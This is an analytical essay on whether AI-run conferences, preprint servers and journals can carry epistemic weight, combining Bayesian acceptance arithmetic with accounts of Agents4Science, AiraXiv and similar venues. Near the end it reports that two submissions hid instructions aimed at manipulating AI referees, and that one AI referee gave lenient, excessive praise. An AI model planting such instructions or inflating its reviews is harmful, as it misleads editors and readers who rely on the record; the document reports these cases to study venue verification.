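# Whether AI-run research venues can carry epistemic weight, and what verification they would need

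## AI-run research venues and what acceptance can tell a reader

An AI-run research venue is a conference, preprint server or journal in which AI agents do most of the writing, the reviewing or both. An AI agent here is a program built on a large language model that can search the literature, write and run code, draft a manuscript and submit it, all by itself. University groups and individual enthusiasts have been opening such venues since 2025, with the usual submission forms, referee reports, decisions and archives. Readers need to know whether a decision from one of these venues is a reason to believe the paper. A venue has *epistemic weight* to the extent that its acceptance of a claim should raise a reader's confidence that the claim is true.

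Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI ran the first conference of this kind, Agents4Science (the *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*), online in October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI system as its primary author, and AI systems also served as referees. The organisers wanted to watch agents attempt research in the open, and were prepared to learn from failures as well as good papers.

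*AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a preprint server open to both human and AI authors. Like other preprint servers, it posts papers before any formal review. An agent can submit a paper, read another AI system's review, revise and resubmit without a person involved. The Agent Journal of Political Science applies the same idea to a journal, with no human reviewers or editors. A person registers an agent and pays a dollar per submission, and the referees come from registered agents that have opted in.

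Discussion platforms are less formal than conferences. The UChicago Data Science Institute describes Agent4Science (a different project from the similarly named Stanford conference) as a social network where agents share, review and debate papers while people configure the agents and observe. The *Claw Institute* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, is a similar platform where agents post ideas and challenge each other's claims.

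### Why they appeared

Part of the reason is that almost all journals and conferences forbid naming an AI as an author. The organisers of Agents4Science argue that this pushes researchers to hide how much of the work a model did.

Volume is probably the larger factor. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, received about 6,700 submissions in 2019 and more than 30,000 in 2025. Pan and colleagues cite a single automated system that produced more than 100 papers in about ten days, and suggest that human moderation and outside peer review may no longer be strictly necessary.

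arXiv, the archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, went the other way. On October 1, 2026 it limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the rule with the figures behind it: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, the last of which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The AI category alone grew about sixfold in two years, as Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, notes. Before AI, Boboris explains, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators dealt individually with the few submitters who went far beyond it. That limit has gone, and the cap is a stopgap while arXiv works out a new one. Gault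 (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, Thomas Dietterich, who blames a fairly small group of authors for sending large numbers of poor papers. Careful authors can wait days or weeks as a result.

Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that it ties the amount of science entering the record to the hours volunteers can spare, and that even rejected submissions count towards the limit of two. This describes the rule fairly. The cap rations moderators' attention and does not test any paper. AI-run venues try to remove the shortage of attention by using machines as referees, which helps readers only if the machines can distinguish good papers from bad ones.

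AI has also strained the old arrangements by weakening a filter that operated before peer review. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, because someone who had spent months on data and analysis was more likely to have something to report. AI has made plausible papers easy to write without making them comparably easy to check.

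### Four jobs, two of which carry weight

A venue can do four separate jobs for a piece of research. It can register a result by attaching a name and a date to it, and certify the work by judging that it meets some standard. It can also correct the paper later, through means such as critical comments, errata and retractions, and archive it so that it stays available. Traditional journals do all four, and readers have got used to treating "published" as a single fact.

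It is risky to treat publication in an AI-run venue as a sign of quality. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, requires a human author with an ORCID iD (a researcher's permanent identifier) who commits to having checked the work for accuracy. The archive mostly registers and stores papers, and relies on the author's word instead of certifying them. On AiraXiv, AI reviews provide feedback but do not determine which papers stay on the server, so a paper's presence there shows little more than that someone posted it and it passed a safety screen. The Agent Journal of Political Science publishes every paper that goes through peer review, including the ones it rejects, together with the reviews and decision letter, so a citation to the journal does not show whether the referees thought the paper was good.

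Registering and archiving a paper give a reader no reason to believe it, because a wrong paper gets a date and a permanent link as easily as a right one. Certification and correction can give a reason, but only if their outcomes differ between right and wrong papers, and that difference can be quantified.

### Acceptance as evidence

Call a paper *sound* if it meets whatever standard the reader cares about. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest here in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

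odds of soundness after acceptance = odds before acceptance × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that the venue accepts a sound paper divided by the chance that it accepts an unsound one.

Suppose that 20% of submissions are sound, and that the venue accepts 60% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 100 submissions, it accepts 12 of the 20 sound papers and 16 of the 80 unsound ones, so the probability that an accepted paper is sound is 12 out of 28, or 43%. That is more than double the 20% for submissions overall, but an accepted paper is still more likely than not to be unsound. The likelihood ratio here is 60/20, or 3. If the venue accepted both kinds equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%, however elaborate the refereeing looked.

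The formula also separates two ways that easier writing makes accepted papers less reliable. It lowers the starting odds. If only 5% of submissions are sound, an accepted paper has a 14% chance of being sound, even with the same referees and the same ratio of 3. Easier writing can also lower the ratio itself, if referees had relied on polish and apparent effort as signs of quality and those signs no longer separate good work from bad.

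Correction after acceptance gives a second ratio by which to multiply the odds that a paper is sound. If readers expose half of the venue's unsound papers within a year and wrongly discredit 5% of the sound ones, the ratio for a paper that survives the year is 95/50, or 1.9. That raises the probability that the paper is sound from 43% to 59%. This works only if people or agents read the papers. If nobody does, a year without objections has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 43%.

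### The cap that the acceptance rate sets

Readers almost never know a venue's likelihood ratio. They often know its acceptance rate, and that alone sets a limit. Write *p* for the share of submissions that are sound and *A* for the share that the venue accepts. By Bayes' rule

P(sound | accepted) = P(accepted | sound) × *p* / *A*

The first factor on the right is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so

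P(sound | accepted) ≤ *p* / *A*

A venue that accepts most submissions cannot add much confidence that a paper is sound, even if its referees never reject a sound one. The table gives the highest possible probability that an accepted paper is sound, for two acceptance rates.

| Share of submissions that are sound | Venue accepts 70% | Venue accepts 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 16% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% |
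| 20% | 29% | 63% |
| 50% | 71% | no cap |

A high acceptance rate limits how much a reader can learn from acceptance, but a low rate does not guarantee that acceptance is informative. If a venue accepted one paper in ten by lottery, sound and unsound papers would be equally likely to get in, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1.

A fixed acceptance rate does not protect quality when submissions get worse. In figures collected by Shan and colleagues, NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5% of papers from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. They describe such rates as functioning more like an administrative target than a quality filter. If a conference accepts 25% of submissions and only 20% of submissions are sound, at most 80% of accepted papers can be sound. If the sound share of submissions falls to 10%, that maximum falls to 40%, but the published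 acceptance rate stays the same.

The cap also depends on the acceptance rule. On ClawReview, which its maker presents in the LessWrong post *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers*, agents write the papers, and a paper is accepted once it has enough positive reviews from other agents. If a rule like this counts only positive reviews and doesn't limit how many reviews a paper can collect, nearly every paper eventually passes and the cap falls towards *p*. ClawReview's maker writes in the same post that most of the agent-written papers they have seen lack novelty and scientific judgement, which suggests that *p* is low.

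### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The most prominent acceptance of an AI-written paper so far came from human referees. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes up the results. With the organisers' consent, the team sent three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Referees knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

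That workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so acceptance could multiply a reader's confidence that a paper was sound by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43. Someone who thought beforehand that 20% of such papers were sound should have moved to 29% at most. The scores are somewhat more informative than the decision. They placed the paper in the top 45% of submissions, which raises the limit to 44%. Lu and colleagues point out that the main conference accepted only 32% of submissions. Their internal review found that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

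The team's selection before submission may well have mattered more than the refereeing. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and chose the final three partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. A paper that has passed that inspection is more likely to be sound than a random output of the system.

The cap also applies only if *p* and *A* describe the same pool of papers. At ICAIS 2025, a conference that used AiraXiv for submissions, three AI reviewers scored each paper and a human expert made the final decision. The conference accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (31.7%) and 16 of 32 human-written ones (50%). The platform may have filtered for quality, as Pan and colleagues infer from this gap, but the same gap would appear if the reviewers disliked the style of AI-written prose. Acceptance rates can't distinguish between these explanations,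 so someone has to find out later which papers were sound.

Without that, the closest thing to a measured likelihood ratio uses another committee's decision as the standard. Lu and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer, a language-model referee, with human reviewers from a 2021 NeurIPS consistency experiment. The human reviewers accepted 48% of the papers that the reference committee had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected, a ratio of about 2.8. On papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83% and 52%, a ratio of about 1.6. Both score 66% on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a reviewer gets right, and the paper treats the two as comparable. But if a reader starts with a 20% chance that the committee would accept a paper, a human acceptance raises it to 41% and an automated one only to 29%. The automated referee is lenient,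 so its rejections are more informative than its acceptances. However, the two sets of papers were different, and agreeing with a committee does not show that a reviewer is right.

### What the stamp is a stamp of

So far, "sound" has stood for whatever the reader cares about, which can be different things. The numbers in a paper may be correct, meaning that the experiment really produced them. The claim drawn from those numbers may be true. And the claim may be important, which usually requires that it be new. Ma makes a related division into validity, novelty and significance, where validity means that the evidence and reasoning support the claim. Ma argues that validity is often the most laborious to check because a referee has to trace the whole argument, whereas an abstract and some knowledge of the field can be enough for a first opinion on the other two.

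A paper can easily have one of these properties without the others. AI-Newton, a system that Torres describes, recovers Newton's second law and the conservation of energy from raw experimental data. Its output is correct, but physicists have known it for centuries. Many of the papers overwhelming arXiv may also be accurate. The complaint that Gault reports is partly about "thin papers of narrow scope" and authors who split one study into several articles, and neither problem is an error of fact.

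Each property has its own starting odds, likelihood ratio and cap. If 60% of submitted papers have correct numbers, 20% make true claims and 5% make important ones, then at a venue that accepts 28%, at most 18% of accepted papers can make important claims, while all of them could have correct numbers. An accept-or-reject decision reduces these separate properties to one bit. The Automated Reviewer, for instance, scores soundness, presentation and contribution separately before it issues a single verdict, and a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell which scores led to it.

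A reader can also check a paper's evidence directly by running the code, recomputing a table from the data, or putting a formal proof through a proof-checking program. These checks test the particular paper, whereas acceptance is evidence about a venue's papers on average. After such a check, acceptance adds only what the referees examined and the reader did not. If the referees saw only the manuscript, and the reader has read it just as competently and also run the code, acceptance adds almost nothing.

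Few readers have time to check a paper themselves, so acceptance will continue to matter. Ma observes that every new reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument again. A referee's check is useful when it spares later readers that work, especially if it covers things they could not easily examine themselves. Publishing the reviews, as Agents4Science and the Agent Journal of Political Science both do, helps to some extent because readers can test a referee's objections against the text. But the journal accepts each agent's account of which model it runs on without checking it, so two favourable reviews there may have come from the same model.

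## What separates producing knowledge from copying its form

An AI-run venue can reproduce nearly everything visible about a journal for very little money. Referee reports, scores, decision letters and an archive are all text or software, and language models write that sort of text well. But a venue can have all of these without accepting sound papers more often than unsound ones. Researchers in science studies, government and organisations have studied lookalike institutions for decades, and their work helps identify what a functioning venue has that an imitation lacks.

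### Form without function

Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* (1974) describes South Sea islanders who had seen planes bring in goods during the war. According to Feynman, they later laid out runways, lit fires along the sides, put a man wearing wooden headphones in a hut, and waited for the planes to come back. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed.

Feynman thought that some educational and psychological research followed the visible methods of science but lacked a particular kind of honesty. Beyond not lying, this honesty requires researchers to report everything that might make their result invalid, commit to publishing the result whichever way it comes out, and check that a theory gets something right besides the facts that suggested it.

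In one of Feynman's examples, an experimenter named Young tried in 1937 to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept going back to the door where the food had last been. Young repainted the doors, changed the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell the doors apart by the sound of the floor until he laid the corridor on sand. According to Feynman, later experimenters neither cited Young nor used the sand, and went on running rats through mazes without knowing which clues the rats were using.

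Organisations can end up copying the form of knowledge production without producing knowledge for ordinary reasons. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many organisations survive because they have the departments and procedures outsiders expect, whether or not these help with the work. This happens most where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and research units. Customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but they cannot discredit a high school graduate as easily.

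Such organisations *decouple* official procedure from daily work because close inspection would expose the gaps between them. They keep the procedures on display, let staff sort out the work informally and reduce inspection to a formality. Data on results tend to disappear. As Meyer and Rowan write, "Schools produce students, not learning." Research papers, like diplomas, are harder to evaluate than products such as cars, so a venue that counts its papers, reviews and decisions can look productive while nobody knows how many of the papers are right.

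Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, or as always harmful, because people who trust an organisation often do unseen work to make it function. That defence is weaker for a venue run by software, where such work happens only if somebody has built it in.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes similar cases in government as *isomorphic mimicry*, in which an institution adopts the outward forms of successful ones and those forms hide that it does not work. In 1996, researchers surveying rural schools in several Indian states found 48% of teachers absent. The government launched a national programme in 2001 that paid for buildings, hiring and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, many schools were in better condition, but the preliminary figure for absent teachers was still 48%. In the Solomon Islands, an aid mission built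 a modern courthouse that was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique's public finances averaged a B on indicators of laws and formal systems, and a C on indicators of what officials did in practice.

Funders unintentionally contribute to this copying because they can count training sessions and reforms more easily than improvements. But copying works for some things. A vaccine that is effective in one country is usually worth importing into another. Pritchett and colleagues argue that copying fails when the work requires many judgements about particular cases, as it does in teaching or deciding court cases. Refereeing also requires many such judgements. Running a paper's code or a proof-checking program is more like using the vaccine, because the program does the same thing wherever it runs.

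An institution can also work well without the familiar form. The Netherlands funds a decentralised mix of schools instead of running them through a large central ministry, and Dutch pupils score at or slightly above the average for rich countries. An AI-run venue could likewise work well without looking like a journal.

### What makes inquiry work

Feynman's remedy was the integrity of the individual researcher. The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, had found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are unusually honest. He thought fraud was rare because scientists were subject to "rigorous policing" by expert colleagues who could verify their results. He now seems to have underestimated fraud, but his explanation suits venues whose authors are programs because it depends on testable results and competent people to test them, not on the author's character.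 Merton also warned that pseudo-science can take hold when qualified peers no longer provide this control, since the public often cannot tell real expertise from an imitation.

Two of the norms Merton identified apply directly to refereeing. *Organised scepticism* means that the institution suspends judgement and examines beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. *Universalism* means that it judges claims, whatever their source, by impersonal criteria set in advance.

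The philosopher Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, starts from the point that data never settle by themselves which theory to accept. Researchers connect data to a hypothesis through background assumptions, and criticism from people with other points of view is what keeps those assumptions from being merely personal. Longino sets four conditions for such criticism to turn a consensus into knowledge:

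- The community has recognised public forums for criticising evidence, methods and reasoning.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to the criticism.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
- Intellectual authority is equal, in the sense that agreement comes from argument among all relevant perspectives and not from power or exclusion.

AI-run venues can easily provide a forum for criticism. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether claims change in response, because an agent can revise its manuscript after every objection without giving up a claim. Variety of perspectives is even harder to judge, since ten referees running on the same model may all offer the same perspective.

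A community could apparently meet these conditions and still agree on something false. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) therefore judges a social practice by whether, on average, it leads its users to believe more truth. Consensus alone is not an intellectual achievement, since people could agree that the earth is flat. On this measure, a rise in someone's confidence in a claim from 40% to 80% is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. Goldman's later *Social Epistemology* (2009) applies the same test to the rules of institutions such as courts.

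Goldman and Moshe Shaked also proved that a reader who updates on evidence by Bayes' rule can expect to move closer to the truth about a claim under certain conditions. The reader must know the real chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and the real chance if it is false. These two chances must differ, and the reader must not already be certain.

In the earlier example, the venue accepted 60% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, and the reader started out 20% confident in each submission. After the decisions, the reader's average confidence is 30% in the sound papers and 17% in the unsound ones. Suppose another venue accepts both kinds equally often, and the reader mistakes it for the first. Each acceptance still raises the reader's confidence to 43%, but only 20% of the accepted papers are sound. A reader who mistakes an imitation venue for a real one is therefore worse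 off than if they had ignored its decisions.

### The dependence criterion

Merton's policing, Longino's responsiveness to criticism and Goldman's requirement that the two chances differ all suggest the same test. A venue carries weight for a claim if *its output would have been different if the claim had been false*. Output includes reviews, labels and corrections as well as decisions. A preprint server that accepts everything could pass the test by attaching a notice to each paper whose results nobody could reproduce.

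A venue's acceptance depends on a claim's truth if the venue would have rejected an equally fluent paper for the same claim had it been false. This test assumes that the author submits the paper either way, as an agent would if instructed to produce a paper whatever the experiments show. A careful author might notice that the claim was false and not submit, but the credit for that would belong to the author rather than the venue. A theorem could not have been false, so the test for a theorem uses a different, false statement with an equally plausible proof. Referees will catch some false claims and miss others, so the dependence is a matter of degree. The likelihood ratio measures it by dividing the probability that the venue accepts a true claim by the probability that it accepts a false one.

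An outsider cannot observe what would have happened, but can ask four questions about how the venue works.

One difference is whether acceptance depends on evidence that the author does not control. The author controls everything in a manuscript, including the polish, which AI has made easy to produce. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a ladder of checks, from lowest to highest: notes on what a paper claims, audits of its methods, running its code, reproducing its results, and testing the finding on independently generated evidence. Running the code shows only that the supplied files produce the stated output, and the author may have chosen the data or written the code to get that output. It is much harder for the author to arrange new, independent evidence in advance.

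*Can a check fail?* Feynman describes how physicists measured the charge of the electron after Robert Millikan had published a value that was slightly too low. They looked harder for mistakes when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his, so the published values rose gradually over a series of measurements instead of jumping to the right one. The physicists had checks, but applied them mainly to results they did not expect. A venue can report how many papers fail each check, but a low number might only mean that the submissions were good. Planting errors in test papers and counting how many the referees catch shows more clearly whether the checks work.

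*Do failures change the record?* Young's discovery about the floor did not improve later experiments, because the people running them ignored it. A referee report that identifies a fatal error has as little effect if the editor accepts the paper anyway, or if the report is posted where the paper's readers never see it.

*Do checkers gain by being right?* Pritchett and colleagues discuss a form of aid called Cash on Delivery, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, a third party verifies the outcome, and the donor pays according to that outcome. A venue could similarly pay referees when later tests bear out their verdicts. For an AI referee, the gain is whatever its developers trained it for or its operator earns from it. An operator who earns a fee per review is rewarded for speed.

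### How methods can get worse without bad faith

A venue can start with good answers to these questions and lose them without anyone cheating. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows how this can happen, using a simulation of competing laboratories.

Each laboratory has a fixed level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false alarms but also fewer experiments. The chance that a false hypothesis tests positive is

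α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) *e*)

where *W* is the laboratory's power, the chance that it detects a true effect. In each round a laboratory tests a new hypothesis with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, and it publishes if the result is positive. Then one of the older laboratories closes. To replace it, the simulation draws a random sample of laboratories, picks the one with the best publication record and copies its methods with small random changes.

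With power at 0.8 and one hypothesis in ten true, the formulas give these results for a laboratory at the model's starting level of effort and one at the minimum:

| Over 1,000 rounds | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false hypothesis tests positive | 5% | 67% |
| Hypotheses tested | 625 | 1,000 |
| True findings published | 50 | 80 |
| False findings published | 28 | 600 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

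In the model, the low-effort laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, so new laboratories tend to copy it. Over many generations, effort falls towards the minimum and most of the literature becomes false. Standards fall only because of which methods get copied, without any laboratory deciding to lower them.

Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat each other's published work, with a heavy penalty for any laboratory whose finding failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, because a low-effort laboratory that happens to escape checking still outscores the careful ones, and high scorers get copied.

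This simplified model shows what such incentives can do, but it doesn't measure how much damage they have done. Smaldino and McElreath also offer some evidence from real research. In reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences going back to 1960, they found that average power to detect small effects was about 24% and had not improved in half a century, despite repeated warnings from methodologists.

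The same process could run much faster among research agents, because copying an agent takes minutes while an academic generation takes years. Someone might try several versions of an agent, keep whichever gets the most papers accepted, and publish its prompts and code for others to copy. If people instead kept the agents whose findings survived independent tests, selection would favour better methods.

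### A sting on human journals

In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013), the science journalist John Bohannon tested whether journals' acceptance of a paper depended on its soundness. He sent 304 open-access journals versions of a fake paper that any competent referee should have rejected, using invented names and institutions. The paper reported that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. It claimed that the effect depended on the dose, but its own graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells, unlike the control cells, had also received a good deal of alcohol, which could explain the whole result.

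By the time Bohannon wrote the article, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60% of these decisions showed no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, 70% accepted it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments about the paper's scientific flaws, and editors accepted 16 of those submissions anyway.

Journals that reached a decision accepted this hopeless paper 62% of the time. Even if they accepted every sound paper, their likelihood ratio as a group could not exceed 1.6 against papers like this one, and subtler errors would presumably have got through more often. Many of these journals looked much the same from outside, but their acceptance rates differed widely. The rate was 82% among publishers on a well-known list of suspected predatory ones and 45% among those in the main directory of open-access journals. *PLOS ONE*, a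 large open-access journal, rejected the paper on its scientific quality.

Many of the journals charged authors a fee on acceptance, so the journals lost income when they rejected a paper. Bohannon did not send the paper to subscription journals, so the sting cannot show whether open access made the problem worse.

The method would be easy to use on AI-run venues. The Agent Journal of Political Science charges a dollar per submission, so a test as large as Bohannon's would cost about $300 there. The organisers should agree to it beforehand so that they can remove the fake papers afterwards.

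### Whether machines can only parody science

Some critics think no test of this kind could help, because science is something people do. Two days before the Agents4Science conference, Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025) included reactions from four researchers. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called the idea, at worst, "an unfunny parody of what science is meant to be". Ciriello argues that science is a collective human enterprise of interpretation, judgement and critique, and that language models produce plausible sequences of words without thinking, knowing or discovering anything.

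Acceptance can be evidence even if nothing in the venue understands the paper. A thermometer understands nothing, but its reading is evidence because it depends on the temperature. A proof that passes a sound proof-checking program is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. Merton's universalism likewise requires judging claims by criteria that ignore their source. Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra, who firmly opposes naming AI systems as authors, says in the same collection that AI has been making scientific discoveries since the field began.

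Ciriello's emphasis on critique is harder to dismiss, and Longino would share it. If authors and referees are similar models, their exchange of comments may be a ceremony in Meyer and Rowan's sense. But the fact that the participants are machines does not establish this. Finding out requires checking whether criticism at a particular venue ever changes what it publishes.

A further difficulty is that nobody can hold an AI system accountable for a paper, as Abbass points out. Zong and Zhang think that people would have to stay involved even if AI became a much better verifier, because people and institutions take responsibility for the shared scientific record and must be able to contest the evidence. Accountability also affects whether checkers gain by being right. A bad reputation has little effect on an agent that its operator can replace under another name, so a person or an organisation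 with something to lose has to take responsibility for it.

Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington had no objection to the conference as an experiment on AI authors and referees, but worried that journalists or the public would mistake it for a substantive research conference. A similar mistake in government is giving a young organisation tasks that are too hard for it too early, which Pritchett and colleagues call *premature load bearing*. People make the same mistake with an experimental venue when they cite a paper's acceptance there as proof of quality.

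### Whether the standard is unfair

Human venues also do badly on the four questions. Many referees see only the manuscript, few journals publish how often their checks fail, referees seldom gain much from being right, and many published findings fail to replicate. Feynman recalls a psychology student at Cornell whose professor forbade her to repeat an earlier experiment before varying it, because someone had already done it. The organisers of an AI-run venue could reasonably ask why critics expect more of them than of human venues.

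AI-run venues should have to meet the same standard as human journals, not a higher one, because readers use it to decide how much to believe in either case. A journal that accepted Bohannon's paper deserves no more trust than an AI-run venue that would have accepted it. An AI-run venue that catches more planted errors than a human journal deserves more trust than that journal.

Human journals, however, have help from outside. Authors may have careers to lose, and other laboratories build on published results and sometimes discover that they are wrong. Merton thought that science owed much of its public standing to technology that visibly worked. These pressures on claims come from outside the journal's procedures, so a new venue does not acquire them by copying a journal's forms and decision letters. If other researchers rarely use a venue's papers, almost all the pressure on its claims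 has to come from the venue's own checks.

AI-run venues also have some advantages in building such checks. They can run the code behind every paper they receive and keep a log of each review. They can also add papers with planted errors to the review queue every week and publish the share that their referees catch. A human editor would soon lose volunteer referees by asking them to review that many fake papers.

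## What the first AI-run venues did and what their checks caught

Three projects have published enough about their own checks for outsiders to judge them. At the Agents4Science conference, AI referees reviewed papers before a panel of human experts did. In 2026 the preprint discussion site alphaXiv brought 936 agents together in a research community that later founded a journal. Station is a simulated research world in which an AI referee decides which papers enter the archive that later agents read. The test for each check is whether its result would have been different if the claim had been false. Several of the checks pass this test, but the refereeing mostly does not.

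### Agents4Science

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete and gave the other 253 to three AI referees, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three had the same instructions and scored every paper from 1 to 6, following NeurIPS's guidelines for referees. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

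That is 19% of the complete submissions, so acceptance could multiply a reader's confidence in a paper by at most 5.3. The AI stage contributes a factor of 3.2 to that limit and the human stage a factor of 1.6. Because the AI referees did most of the filtering, the value of an acceptance depends heavily on what in a paper raised or lowered their scores.

| AI referee | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score (79 papers) |
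|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's scores were, on average, more than 2.5 points away from the human scores. A referee that gave every paper a 3.5 without reading it would never have been off by more than 2.5. Gemini's scores could still have been useful for ranking papers, since a lenient referee can put them in the right order. But the organisers averaged the three referees' scores and applied a fixed threshold, so Gemini's leniency had a lot of influence on which papers passed. A paper that got a 3, below the middle of the scale, from both GPT-5 and Claude still reached the human experts if Gemini gave it a 6.

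The three sets of scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. That is better than no agreement, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The organisers had also adjusted the AI referees' instructions until their scores for papers from two past ICLR conferences tracked the human scores as closely as possible. This teaches a model to predict what human referees will think of a manuscript.

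The experts saw only papers that the AI referees had scored highly. Nobody knows how many of the other 174 were sound, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio. Selecting papers for high AI scores also distorts the distances in the table, because it tends to favor papers that the AI referees overrated. Sending the experts a random sample of the low-scoring papers would have helped with both problems.

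Pan and colleagues report that AI evaluations at ICAIS 2025 correlated positively with the human experts' final decisions. This is weak evidence of independent agreement if the experts had read the AI scores before deciding. The experts at Agents4Science could not read the AI scores before deciding, so their disagreement with Gemini is more informative than the agreement at ICAIS.

#### What the conference's checks caught

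The AI referees found real mistakes. In one submission, all three noticed that the abstract did not match the content, and one pointed out that the paper named different genes as its top biomarker in different places. In another, a referee noticed that the text gave an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.0148 while a table gave 0.005. Such contradictions within a manuscript are worth catching, and a tired human might miss them, but looking for them would not reveal a false claim that the manuscript states consistently.

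Gemini also gave excessive praise. It called one paper "technically flawless" and "rigorously evaluated", but the human expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper reported only the favourable results.

The automated reference check did better. A program searched the web for the title of every reference and flagged those it could not match, and the organisers posted a public notice on the paper's page. About 44% of the papers (111 of 253) had no flagged references, so more than half cited at least one work that the program could not find. This check passes the test because its result depended on whether the cited work existed, which an author cannot change by writing well. But the program did not check whether a reference was relevant to the sentence that cited it, and some flags may have been false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues give no separate acceptance rate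 for flagged papers, so the notices may have warned readers without affecting decisions.

A second program searched for hidden instructions to the AI referees. It found attempts to manipulate them in two papers, and the conference accepted neither. How many attempts the program missed, if any, is unknown.

Agents4Science held a single round of review with no rebuttal or revision, so authors and reviewers could not correct errors by debating them. It told authors in advance that it expected AI referees to miss some mistakes. It published every submission and review and asked readers to report errors, so correction depended on readers choosing to check.

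#### How much the AI did

Authors had to state how much AI contributed to forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. Papers with at least 95% AI contribution at all four stages made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues read this as a sign that better work had more human involvement.

The evidence that human help raised quality is suggestive at best. The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and 7 accepted papers, an acceptance rate of 12%, against 21% for everything else. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly one time in ten. Authors also reported their own AI share and had an obvious incentive to exaggerate it at a conference for AI-led work. And if the comparison covers all papers in which AI did *most* of the work at every stage, their share barely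 changes, from 56.7% of submissions to 55.3% of acceptances.

*The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of research agents, counts five fully AI-generated papers among those the conference accepted, possibly using a stricter definition. One of the five was Denario's own and received the maximum score. Its makers liked the paper too, but they had produced it on a laptop with a very limited dataset and had trained the model for only five passes through the data. They thought it needed improvements and a reliable analysis of how the results scale before it was submitted to a journal.

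In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025), Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped review the submissions, said the papers were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She warned that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement. Silvia Terragni of Upwork was more impressed, because ChatGPT had proposed the idea for a study that became one of the conference's three top papers.

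Min Min Fong, an economist at Berkeley, used AI to study car towing in San Francisco. The AI kept giving the wrong date for when the city's rule on waiving towing fees took effect, and Fong found the error before submission by checking the original source. If the paper had used the wrong date consistently, it would have looked fine to a referee who had only the manuscript.

### Experiments that nobody ran

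*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that takes a published machine-learning paper and its code and tries to improve the method. An early version produced three papers for the Agents4Science conference, which rejected them. The AI referees generally found the papers clear and technically sound, with plenty of ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters). But they objected that the improvements were small, the ideas incremental, the comparisons few and the theory thin. The agent's developers thought these criticisms were fair.

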